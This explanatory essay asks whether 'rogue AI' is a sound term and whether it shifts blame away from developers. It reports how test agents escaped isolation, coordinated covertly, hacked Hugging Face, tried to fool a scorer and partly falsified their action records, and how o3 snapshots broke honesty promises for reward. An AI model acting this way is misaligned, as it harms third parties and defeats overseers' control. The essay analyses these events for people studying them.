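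An earlier version of the experiment had failed because it gave the model only one party's preference, and the model treated that as a clue to everyone else's. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was told that an invented European law favored a certain style. It inferred that the leadership agreed with the law and adopted the style. The new version removed the ambiguity by giving the model two parties' conflicting preferences. The researchers tested it on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

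They then applied it to snapshots from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots favored the grader more than earlier ones did, while the balance between the other parties stayed roughly the same. The most striking result came from a test in which the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

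| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early snapshot and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late one.

Højmark and colleagues say they changed the model's "beliefs", but their measurement requires beliefs only in the as-if sense. By assuming that the late snapshot does what the grader rewards, they correctly predicted which way its behavior would move when they changed the documents. Assuming that it does what the developers want would have led them to predict the opposite. This predictive success has limits. The snapshots had no safety training, so they weren't the o3 that the public used. The trend was stronger on some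 tests than on others, and the researchers claim nothing beyond the kinds of coding task they tried. The method also doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) give a more general warning in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too much on striking anecdotes, and had no strong theory to test. They see the same habits in AI studies that present a few alarming transcripts, lack proper control conditions, and describe the results in words like "intends" and "deceives".

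The o3 experiment avoids much of this problem. It compares two copies of the model, each a control for the other, and counts what they did. The paper also quotes passages in which models reason about their graders, but it labels them cherry-picked. Summerfield's warning applies more strongly to events that nobody designed as an experiment.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each AI agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet and, for this test, from each other. They got around both barriers, and many of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code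 on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta soon reported that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

A day after OpenAI admitted its part, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran a news story with the word "rogue" in its headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on site reading the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board and about 700 in the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit didn't give access to the hidden string.

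Within hours, the agents found a shortcut to the right answers for all their tasks. They had also read, in a published paper about the test, that the scorer would check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted its answer and received full marks. But hundreds of them kept working for days and attacked another company to look for clues about the check.

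It is hard to explain this without saying what the agents "believed", because their behavior can be explained by a mistaken picture of the grader but not by what the grader really did. The intentional stance is most useful in cases like this. The episode looks much like what the o3 experiment deliberately produced with invented documents.

A single goal doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior, however. METR found agents that ran risky experiments to benefit the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that unless it thought the score was already lost. Some agents did reason that theirs probably was, but others wrote about fairness and helping their peers. OpenAI thinks the agents' tendency to communicate came partly from training in which they were meant to cooperate.

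Summerfield's warning applies here too, because OpenAI and METR read different motives into the same attack. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken in to get the test's answers. Five weeks later, METR judged that most of the attackers were after information about the scorer. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of it to AI agents, and they warn that these agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

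### Were the acts forbidden?

Two months later, the journalist Eoin Higgins argued that such acts do not count as going rogue. He was writing about OpenAI's September 2026 report that its agents had got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, after failing to finish their assigned tasks. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) describes the acts as "unexpected—but not restricted". He takes "rogue" to imply that a system independently decided to do something prohibited. The agents had been doing fairly mundane data collection, and he saw no sign that anyone had told them not to hack. He writes that OpenAI could easily have told them, and that its failure to do so suggests it wanted to see what they would do.

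Higgins is right to ask about the instructions. If a system completes its task by a method nobody thought to rule out, its instructions were incomplete, but this may not be evidence of a separate goal.

His evidence that there was no rule is weak, though. He infers it from a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentions a review of the agents' "use of internet access", which doesn't show whether a rule existed. He also quotes OpenAI as saying that agents sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". That could mean the agents broke a rule they had at the time, or just that OpenAI regretted what they did afterwards.

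He goes further when he writes that AI can't take independent actions at all. He may be right if "independent" means arising from a will of its own. But if it means that no person chose the act, he contradicts himself, since he says the agents in the database cases acted in ways OpenAI didn't predict.

His argument fits the July breach less well. METR reports that the instructions required each agent to use one particular flaw and counted any other route as a failure. The agents discussed this rule at length and tried to get around it. Still, Higgins could point out that OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure how well they could do it. In a hacking test, an agent might take a security barrier to be part of the exercise.

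Some of the agents' reasoning counts against this innocent reading. In passages that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might help with the goal. Another paused over the harm to real systems, then continued after a third agent posted "GO" on the message board, as if that were permission. A few refused, and one of them wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produces its behavior, but these passages show that the agents could distinguish the test from somebody else's computers.

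### A failure of intelligence?

Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it imagines a machine with general intelligence that carries out a command so literally that it ruins everyone. A chess engine can be that single-minded because its world is closed and its goal never comes into question. A truly general intelligence would meet unexpected obstacles, as people do, and ask whether its plan still made sense. They argue that language models can't do this and call them "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the context has begun and can't see that it has become absurd. They therefore take the Hugging Face breach to show the limits of a model's generality.

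The breach offers them some support. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An engineer whose task turned out to be impossible would normally tell somebody, but the agents rarely gave up. As they put more effort into reasoning, some tried riskier things.

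But the argument rules out rogue AI partly by definition. If general intelligence includes the ability to question a foolish plan, then no generally intelligent system will carry one out blindly. A system that lacks that ability could still be extremely good at breaking into computers, and many proponents would say this combination is just what worries them. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems pose risks. Their argument also leaves out a machine that questions its plan, sees that people would object, and goes ahead anyway.

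Archer and Suhendra have a harder time explaining the agents that refused. They could say that these agents were only extending a different plot, one about an AI system with scruples, but then no behavior on a screen could count against the theory. OpenAI's response may provide a fairer test. The company is now training models to recognize a broken task and then ask for clarification or stop. If that works in settings unlike those used in training, models can learn at least the outward behavior of stepping back from a task.

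OpenAI's own explanation is less philosophical and lists four patterns: cheating to get a higher reward, persistence with seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during training that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. It calls the incident a "warning shot", says that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", and treats the incident as evidence that loss of control is now possible. Proponents have drawn that conclusion for years, and the ordinary engineering causes OpenAI describes don't rule it out.

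### What proponents made of it

Four months before the breach, the AI researcher David Krueger had declared the argument over. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) describes three incidents from a few weeks that spring. In the clearest, a safety director at Meta told her AI agent not to act without her approval. It began deleting her emails in bulk and kept going despite her repeated orders to stop, until she shut it down. This meets Higgins's standard, since the agent did what its user had prohibited. It is much weaker evidence of rogue AI in the 2023 sense, because the damage was to an inbox and she was able to shut the agent down. Krueger also counts an agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, though he concedes that nobody knows why.

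Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave a more detailed reading in late August, before Higgins or Archer and Suhendra had written. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compares the breach with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its code would pass. In the breach, more than a thousand agents had cooperated on long projects, and some had worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. To her, this felt more than halfway from the earlier cheating to an AI takeover. She expected that within about six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

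Her forecast goes well beyond the evidence, as she partly acknowledges. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, but Cotra writes that they made little effort to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have done so if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Here she is using the as-if reading again, to predict what similar systems would do with a different target. Her prediction may be right, but nobody has tested it as Højmark and colleagues tested theirs.

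Other proponents thought that OpenAI had underreacted. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company treats the problem as "mostly prosaic".

### The facts that would decide it

Under the 2023 definition, a rogue AI pursues goals against human interests, and people can't steer or stop it. Breaking a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a system could do terrible harm that nobody had thought to forbid, and ignoring a formatting rule about quotation marks doesn't make a system rogue. Bengio's definition doesn't mention rules.

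Whether a system broke a rule is evidence about its goal. If people explicitly forbade an act, and the system registered the ban but acted anyway, then following instructions can't explain the act. The two disputed cases differ considerably on this point.

| Question | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Outside databases, reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did people ask for? | Hacking of test software through one specified flaw | Mostly routine research and data collection |
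| What did they rule out? | Other routes to the answer; they also blocked the internet and contact between agents | Unclear; Higgins sees no sign of a ban on hacking |
| Did the agents register a limit? | Many did, in their written reasoning | Higgins gives no evidence either way |
| Could people stop them? | Yes, after they noticed | OpenAI was still reviewing the activity in late September |

The July agents acted as though they had a goal that OpenAI had not given them, to get a passing score by any route. That partly meets the first half of the definition, although wanting to pass a test is very different from being hostile to human interests. The agents did not meet the second half, because Hugging Face locked the remaining ones out on July 13 and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on July 19. The companies took days to act largely because they hadn't noticed. OpenAI says a monitoring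 system like the one it now uses would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

People could evidently steer the models too. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the test with the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the instructions. METR describes a rule about which flaw the agents could use, not a rule against attacking other companies.

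A more informative experiment would repeat the test, but clearly forbid agents from touching outside systems and give them full credit for reporting that a task is impossible. If the break-ins stopped, the July agents would look like powerful tools with badly written instructions. If agents noted the ban and broke in anyway, Higgins's objection would fail for those agents, and the dispute would then be about whether anyone could stop them.

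## Does the term shift blame from developers to machines?

OpenAI's staff designed the July test, turned off some of the models' usual safeguards, and took days to notice that the agents had attacked another company. Anyone who reads only that the models "went rogue" learns none of this. Critics think the word "rogue" often hides what developers did, so that people blame the machine instead.

The claim that "rogue AI" shifts blame from developers to machines is about how people react to words, so researchers can test it. Experiments so far give it only weak support. People who see AI as human-like blame it somewhat more, but they still tend to put most of the blame on companies and programmers. No published study seems to have tested the word "rogue".

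### Moral outsourcing

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who has run ethics teams at Accenture and Twitter, coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" for the habit of shifting responsibility for a product from its makers to the product itself. She made the point in a 2018 TED talk, saying "You would never say 'my racist toaster' or 'my sexist laptop'". In a later Guardian interview, which the Berkman Klein Center announced in *‘I do not think ethical surveillance can exist’* (2023), she argues that talking about AI as if it were sentient and made choices makes bias seem impossible to fix and each new product seem inevitable.

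The toaster comparison works because people know that somebody designed the toaster. But people also complain about faulty toasters without excusing the manufacturer, and a complaint about the product is usually the first step in a complaint about the company. The risk of shifting blame comes from words like "racist" and "rogue", which people normally use for someone who could have behaved better. Even these words are hard to avoid. If a hiring program rejects women although none of its designers wanted it to, "sexist algorithm" is a short and fairly accurate description of what it does. Chowdhury's objection applies when people use such a description without asking who built the program and who decided to use it.

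Hendrycks and colleagues mention toasters too, but as examples of tools, in contrast to AI agents. That difference matters for predicting what a system will do, but much less for assigning blame, since employers often have to answer for what their employees do at work even though employees make their own decisions.

Gebru, Bender and two co-authors had made a similar complaint about the March 2023 pause letter. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on March 31 by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They say the letter's language inflates what the systems can do, leads people to trust chatbots uncritically, and "misattributes agency" (reproduced in Axbom 2023). They write that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They also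 reject the idea that society must adapt to a technological future that is already on its way, and describe the race to build larger systems as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" (reported in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

This fairly describes the letter's tone, but the letter didn't excuse developers. It called on AI laboratories to stop training larger systems, which makes sense only if the laboratories are making decisions, and it called for legal liability for harm caused by AI. The critics have a better case against the letter's most quoted lines, about nonhuman minds that might replace people, because those lines don't mention any company.

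On the day of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the phrase "risks from AI" implies "an autonomous rogue agent" and leaves out people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argue that whatever harm a rogue AI might one day do, a "rogue human" with help from AI is far more likely to do it much earlier.

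The argument is persuasive for weapons. A system that could design a plague by itself could first help someone who wanted one, and such people already exist. The argument is weaker for harms that hardly anyone wants and for systems that outsiders cannot use yet. A developer's staff run a new model before anyone else can misuse it, and in the July breach nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But because Lazar and colleagues include negligence and recklessness, a company that ran an unsafe test could also count as a rogue human. Under that reading, "rogue human" covers many of the same events as "rogue AI" and has the advantage of identifying the person responsible.

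They also write that the future of AI is within "our collective control", perhaps more so than that of pandemics or climate change, and ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants god-like AI at all. People who think of AI as a force with its own plans may never ask that question.

Malik worried about the same fatalism in his June 2023 column. People fear that AI will "eliminate jobs", he writes, when governments and corporations make the real decisions. Headline writers warn of racist algorithms, he says, while the people who created and deployed them stay almost hidden. He thinks regulation then becomes a way to protect humans from machines, imposed from above, instead of a way for people to decide together how to use machines. That November, the *Observer* ran his follow-up with a headline to the effect that AI doesn't cause harm by itself. The column appears on his site as *Artificial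 Intelligence and Human Exploitation* (2023).

Writers still make this charge. The philosopher Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more people humanize AI, the more easily its creators can dodge responsibility. Galbraith (2026) asks in *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* whether the companies that warn about their models' dangers should have to deal with those dangers.

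### The decisions behind Reid's arrest

Malik's main example is Randal Quran Reid, who spent six days in a Georgia jail after a false face-recognition match. Malik blames human decisions more than AI. Those he holds responsible include the people who built and trained the software, those who deployed it, those who accepted the match without question, and those who told a judge that "a credible source" had identified Reid.

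Court papers identify some of these people. Reid's *Complaint for Damages* (2023), the lawsuit he filed that September, gives a detailed account, though only from his side. In June 2022, several people used a stolen credit card to buy more than $12,500 worth of designer purses at a consignment store in Metairie, outside New Orleans. Andrew Bartholomew, a detective with the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office, took still pictures from the store's video. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, Bartholomew got the match from Clearview AI, a company whose software compares faces with photographs it gathers from the internet.

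On July 18 Bartholomew swore that a credible source had told him the man in the video was Reid. He didn't mention the software. He added that he had looked up Reid's driver's license photograph, which appeared to match. A judge signed the warrant that afternoon. Bartholomew swore nearly identical affidavits against two other men, each citing a credible source, and the authorities later recalled those warrants as well.

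| Decision | Who made it | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the match as an identification | The detective | Check where Reid was in June; Clearview's guidelines told users to do further research |
| Write "a credible source" in the affidavit | The detective | Say that the source was software, so that the judge could weigh it |
| Use the software without a written policy or adequate training, as Reid alleges | The sheriff | Have other investigators review each match, as New Orleans police did |
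| Get a second warrant, in Baton Rouge | Another police force | Ask how the first force had identified him |
| Keep Reid in jail after he said he had never been to Louisiana | Officers in two states | Compare him with the video sooner |

The last alternative would have been easy. According to Reid, the man in the video was 30 to 40 pounds heavier than he was, had lighter skin, and lacked the mole on Reid's face. The sheriff's office withdrew its warrant the day Reid's lawyer brought in photographs and videos of him. A deputy chief wrote in January 2023 that officers had known from the start that they needed other evidence before seeking an arrest.

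A headline about a "facial recognition error" would leave out almost everything in the table. The software did make a mistake, and Reid's complaint cites research showing that such systems misidentify black people far more often than white people. But Clearview warned customers in its guidelines that mistakes would happen, and several people then had the chance to catch this one.

Reid's arrest supports Malik's view that talk of machines can hide human decisions. It is much weaker evidence about rogue AI, because nobody claimed that the software had gone rogue. The detective did the reverse of moral outsourcing by hiding the software behind a phrase that people would normally take to mean a human informant. If he had openly blamed the software, the judge might have asked better questions.

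The case also shows that critics don't all blame the same people. Gebru and her colleagues hold AI's builders accountable, but police officers made most of the decisions in the table, and Clearview had told them not to rely on its product alone. Reid sued the sheriff and the detective (Fortune, 2023), but not Clearview. In May 2025 he accepted a $200,000 settlement from the sheriff's office, which didn't admit fault.

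### What proponents say about developers

Proponents can point out that they blame developers at length. Three of the four categories in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme concern human conduct. The fourth is rogue AIs, and the chapter on it criticizes Microsoft by name on its first page. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and in less than a day it was writing hateful tweets learned from other users. Seven years later the company released its Bing chatbot, which tried to persuade a reporter to leave his wife and told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail him. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Microsoft has not learned its lesson and "continues to rush its products to market".

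Their proposals also concern people. They want companies to "bear legal liability for the actions of their AIs". One option is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. They would extend liability to companies that rent out computing power, to discourage them from hosting a runaway system. Developers would have to show that a training plan was safe before starting, and a chief risk officer would review decisions that might otherwise depend on "the whims of a company's CEO". Eventually, they write, governments may need to take direct control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through an international project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

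So the charge of moral outsourcing doesn't fit what Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A critic can reply that few people read a paper of more than 50 pages, while millions see the word "rogue" in a headline. This is reasonable, though headlines differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in its headline that OpenAI had "blamed" the hacking on its models, so readers could at least tell that the models were OpenAI's and that OpenAI was blaming them.

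Some of the paper's wording also supports the criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues call the cause of rogue AI "internal", describe control as "an inherent problem with this technology", and say it needs more technical work than the other risks do. Calling the problem inherent makes it sound as if nobody chose it, but people at Microsoft chose to release a chatbot that learned from strangers, and Twitter users chose to teach it abuse.

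Another example in the same paper shows how a label can affect who gets blamed. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally reversed the sign of its reward during a code cleanup. The model trained overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. A newspaper could have reported that the AI had gone rogue. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the episode as an organizational risk, which leads readers to ask who checked the code, but they classify Tay as a rogue AI. In both cases people made a mistake and a machine then produced vile text, so it would be hard to say why only Tay's failure should be attributed to the machine.

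The chapter on the AI race also shifts responsibility away from developers, this time to competition. Hendrycks and colleagues write that humans have only "nominal influence" over which AI systems spread, and that the good intentions of people at AI companies "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". Executives could find this a convenient excuse. Gebru and her co-authors insist that the race is a set of decisions, so they have a stronger objection to these lines than to anything in the chapter on rogue AIs. But Hendrycks and colleagues use the argument to call for regulation, so that companies can choose differently without falling behind.

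### Whom do people blame?

Freire and colleagues write that after a self-driving car crashes, someone who thinks of the car as human-like may talk about its poor judgment, although the responsibility lies with its developers, the company or its operators. In the extreme, they write, companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". But they add that researchers still need controlled and long-term studies to find out how much such framing matters.

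Some of this research concerns credit instead of blame. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein and colleagues had roughly 320 people read a story that presented an AI either as a human artist's tool or as an artist itself. People who read about the AI as an artist saw it as more human-like, though the difference was fairly small (about 0.3 of a standard deviation, based on the reported statistics). They also gave the AI more responsibility for the work. Earlier research on robots, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, found a similar effect. People gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy hadn't contributed to the result.

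In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), participants read about several cases of harm and divided responsibility among four parties. On average, they gave about 40 percent to the programmer, 35 percent to the company, 17 percent to the government, and 8 percent to the AI.

Participants who thought the AI had more of a mind blamed it more. The correlation was 0.36 for the ability to think and act and 0.39 for the ability to feel, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also blamed the company less, but these correlations were weaker, at −0.19 and −0.23, so beliefs about the AI's mind accounted for only about 4 or 5 percent of the variation in blame for the company. Part of this relationship arose because the shares of blame had to add up to 100, so more blame for the AI left less for everyone else. A correlation also can't show that seeing a mind in the AI caused participants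 to blame the company less.

Seeing human motives in a machine doesn't necessarily help the company that uses it. If a company's hiring program rejects women, people who think of the program as prejudiced may be angry with the company for using it. Insisting that AI is only a tool might reduce that anger, because people may then blame a technical fault instead.

Calling AI a tool doesn't stop people from blaming it. *Intelligence brings responsibility*, a 2023 study, found that participants held an AI assistant partly responsible, even though most of them later described it as a tool.

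### Changing only the words

The most relevant experiments describe the same events in different words. Wording affects how much readers blame a person. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment about a Mrs. Smith, who reaches for a napkin at dinner. Readers blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that she "toppled the candle" than when they read that the candle toppled.

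Petersen and Almor tried something similar with a fictional chatbot, Dr. A.I., whose dangerous advice puts several people in the hospital and kills one. In one version, Dr. A.I. tried to give accurate advice and "made an error". In the other, a company had designed it to give accurate advice, and the program generated a dangerous recommendation. Students rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100. The final sample was 122 students, after excluding people who hadn't finished or couldn't remember the story.

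| Party | Average rating, AI as agent | Average rating, AI as instrument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 | +2.8 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 | +0.8 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 | +0.7 |

On average, the wording made almost no difference, though the company was blamed slightly more when the AI was described as the agent. The sample was small, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the company's difference runs from −5 to +11 points, so the averages don't rule out a modest shift in either direction.

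Petersen and Almor consider the averages uninformative because many students chose exactly 0, 50 or 100. They used a statistical model that works with the order of the ratings and accounts for each student's experience with AI. In this model, the agent wording lowered the company's rated responsibility (*p* = 0.036), by an amount that depended on experience. It also raised the AI's rated responsibility among students with little experience of AI. These results fit the critics' charge, but they deserve some caution because the effect shows up only in the model. Both versions also ended with the victims' families preparing to sue the company, which may have prompted all the students to blame it.

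A much larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found little effect. In it, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of news articles and other explanatory texts about either language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. Half the texts used human-like language, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do". The others had the same content in plainer words, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Some of the plainer texts also said that companies used recommendation systems to influence what people bought, instead of saying that the systems influenced it.

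Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by their responsibility for harm that AI caused in short stories. They also answered questions about loss of control and other matters. The wording made no substantial difference to their views. The samples were large enough to give the study a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so any immediate effect is probably small.

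Hou and colleagues also tested whether reading could change people's minds in a single session. They gave another 97 people unedited articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. These articles did change readers' views substantially, and led them to describe AI in more human-like terms. A text's claims about AI therefore seem to matter more than whether it uses verbs normally reserved for people. "Rogue" is hard to classify on this basis because it is both a human-like word and a warning.

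The study is a limited test of whether the term shifts blame. A ranking doesn't show that a reader has cut the company's share of the blame from 70 to 50 percent if the company still comes first. Developers and deployers also shared a single place in the ranking, so it wouldn't show blame moving from one to the other, a shift that would have mattered in Reid's case. Participants read background material about AI, whereas someone who reads that a system "went rogue" is reading a description of the event they will judge. Hou and colleagues also allow that months of exposure could have an effect that one session didn't.

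Experiments that change how much an AI system does on its own, and not just how people describe it, suggest that greater AI autonomy does little to reduce blame for developers. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compared cases in which the AI had low or medium agency. The AI's agency affected how much participants blamed the AI and the person using it, but made no significant difference to how much they blamed the developer. Participants also did not distinguish between a developer who had skipped safety evaluations and one who had ignored the results for profit. Adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but hardly changed their judgments of the AI, so in this experiment people mostly moved responsibility from one human to another.

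None of these studies compares "the AI went rogue" with another account of the same event. Researchers could easily test this by giving people one report of the July breach under different headlines, such as "AI models go rogue and hack company" and "OpenAI test leads to attack on company", and asking how much of the blame and the cost OpenAI should bear. Letting people rate each party separately would avoid the arithmetic problem in Joo's figures. The experiment would need about 400 people per headline to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two headlines.

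### Blame and legal liability

Even when the public blames a program for harm, the victim has to sue a person or an organization, because a program has no money and can't be a defendant. Petersen and Almor note that some companies have nevertheless tried to argue that they aren't legally responsible for what their AI tells people. The best-known attempt failed in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

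Blaming the machine could still affect a verdict, because juries often divide fault into percentages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the user and the AI itself, and then to divide it again with the AI removed from the list. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants gave 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Once the AI is removed, its 15 percent has to go to one or more of the other three.

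| How jurors might reassign the AI's 15 percent | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| In proportion to the existing shares | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| In equal parts | 15% | 45% | 40% |

The first row is the right result if the deployer should answer for its AI. The researchers use it as a reference and call departures from it "blame leakage". On a $100,000 claim, if each party pays only its own share, equal division would save the deployer $10,000 compared with the first row, and the victim would bear half of that.

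The victim can lose much more where the law has what the study's title calls a liability cliff. In many American states, people who bear about half or more of the fault for their own injury recover nothing. Suppose jurors assign 45 percent of the fault to the victim and 15 percent to the AI. If they then divide the AI's share proportionally among the other parties, the victim's share rises to 53 percent, and in those states the victim gets nothing, even if the jurors never meant to excuse the company.

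If jurors assign part of the fault to the machine and nobody pays for that part, developers could have less reason to be careful. Say a developer can spend $1 million on testing that would reduce the chance of a $50 million accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. If the developer has to pay for the whole accident, its expected cost is $2.5 million without the testing and $2 million with it, so the testing is worthwhile. If jurors assign 40 percent of the fault to the machine, the developer's expected cost is $1.5 million without the testing and $1.6 million with it. Skipping the tests then saves the developer $100,000 but raises the total expected cost, including losses the developer doesn't pay for, by $500,000.

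Some legal difficulties would remain even if people always described AI as a tool. The usual way of finding fault is to identify an actor, establish a duty and connect a breach of it to an injury. AIhub points out that this method assumes the actors are human and their decisions follow one another in a traceable order. An AI agent's actions can depend on its training data, objectives, design and what it encounters in use, and no single person controls all of these. Strict liability would avoid much of this problem because victims wouldn't have to find the careless decision, though they would still have to show that the company's system caused the harm.

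Where liability does require carelessness, a company may argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its system did. Saying that the system "went rogue" might persuade a jury of this, but it would be an odd defense for a company whose chief executive signed the extinction statement. Proponents have spent years describing in detail how developers could lose control of an AI system, and a victim's lawyer could use those warnings as evidence that the company knew the risk.

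## Why might warnings about rogue AI crowd out present harms?

Many critics think warnings about rogue AI do victims more harm than good, even if old warnings may help a victim's lawyer in court. They say people who worry about a future machine have less time and money for somebody like Randal Quran Reid. This claim holds only if rogue AI and present harms compete for the same limited resource, and if that resource does more good when it goes to present harms. Most critics in 2023 asserted the first condition and assumed the second, though two essays contain arguments for both.

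### Concern, coverage, money and laws

The critics weren't all talking about the same resource. Some meant public concern, while others meant press coverage, money and researchers, or law-making.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argued mainly that the warnings draw concern away from present harms. She told Fast Company in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton's alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes the fuller reason she gave Slate. AI already threatens low-wage workers, black people, women and disabled people, she said, and arguments about existential risk imply that nobody need act until a threat reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world". The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* makes a similar moral point about people AI is harming today.

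Whittaker objects that some people's danger is treated as mattering more than others', so her objection would apply even if people could worry about any number of problems at once. But people who warn about rogue AI don't ask anyone to wait for help with present harms, and a rogue AI that killed everyone would also kill low-wage workers.

It isn't clear that worrying about rogue AI makes people less concerned about present harms. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*, wrote that the vast majority of Americans in recent polling saw an existential threat, "no doubt" because famous people kept telling them there was one. The Center for AI Safety's press release for its extinction statement cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, so much of the public was worried before the statement came out. This polling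 doesn't show that anyone had stopped caring about bias. Mark Riedl, a Georgia Institute of Technology professor who himself claimed that rogue AI warnings crowd out present harms, told VentureBeat that worry is "in infinite supply", unlike research funding and attention.

Press coverage is scarcer, since a front page has room for only a few stories. On the day of the statement, Timnit Gebru compared the constant talk of existential risk to a DDoS attack, in which hackers flood a server with traffic so that real visitors can't get in. Riedl complained that journalists often report existential threats "as fact", and that readers learn from the repetition to care only about dangers to civilization.

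Gebru and her co-authors wrote a reply to the March pause letter, which Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go* quotes. They liked some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms went too far, because their own list of those harms includes the spread of synthetic media.

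Burrell (2023), who directs research at the institute Data & Society, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* that the extinction statement was dominating the news and seemed meant to drown out subjects such as racial bias in face recognition and the exploitation of workers. She drew on a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell about the "proximate future", a future that technologists always describe as about to arrive. Dourish and Bell thought this habit distracts people from the present and excuses technologists from responsibility for it.

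But Burrell also mentions that the European Union was then moving toward an AI law focused on the present concerns of copyright, privacy and police use of AI. Lawmakers can evidently keep working on a subject even when newspapers cover it less.

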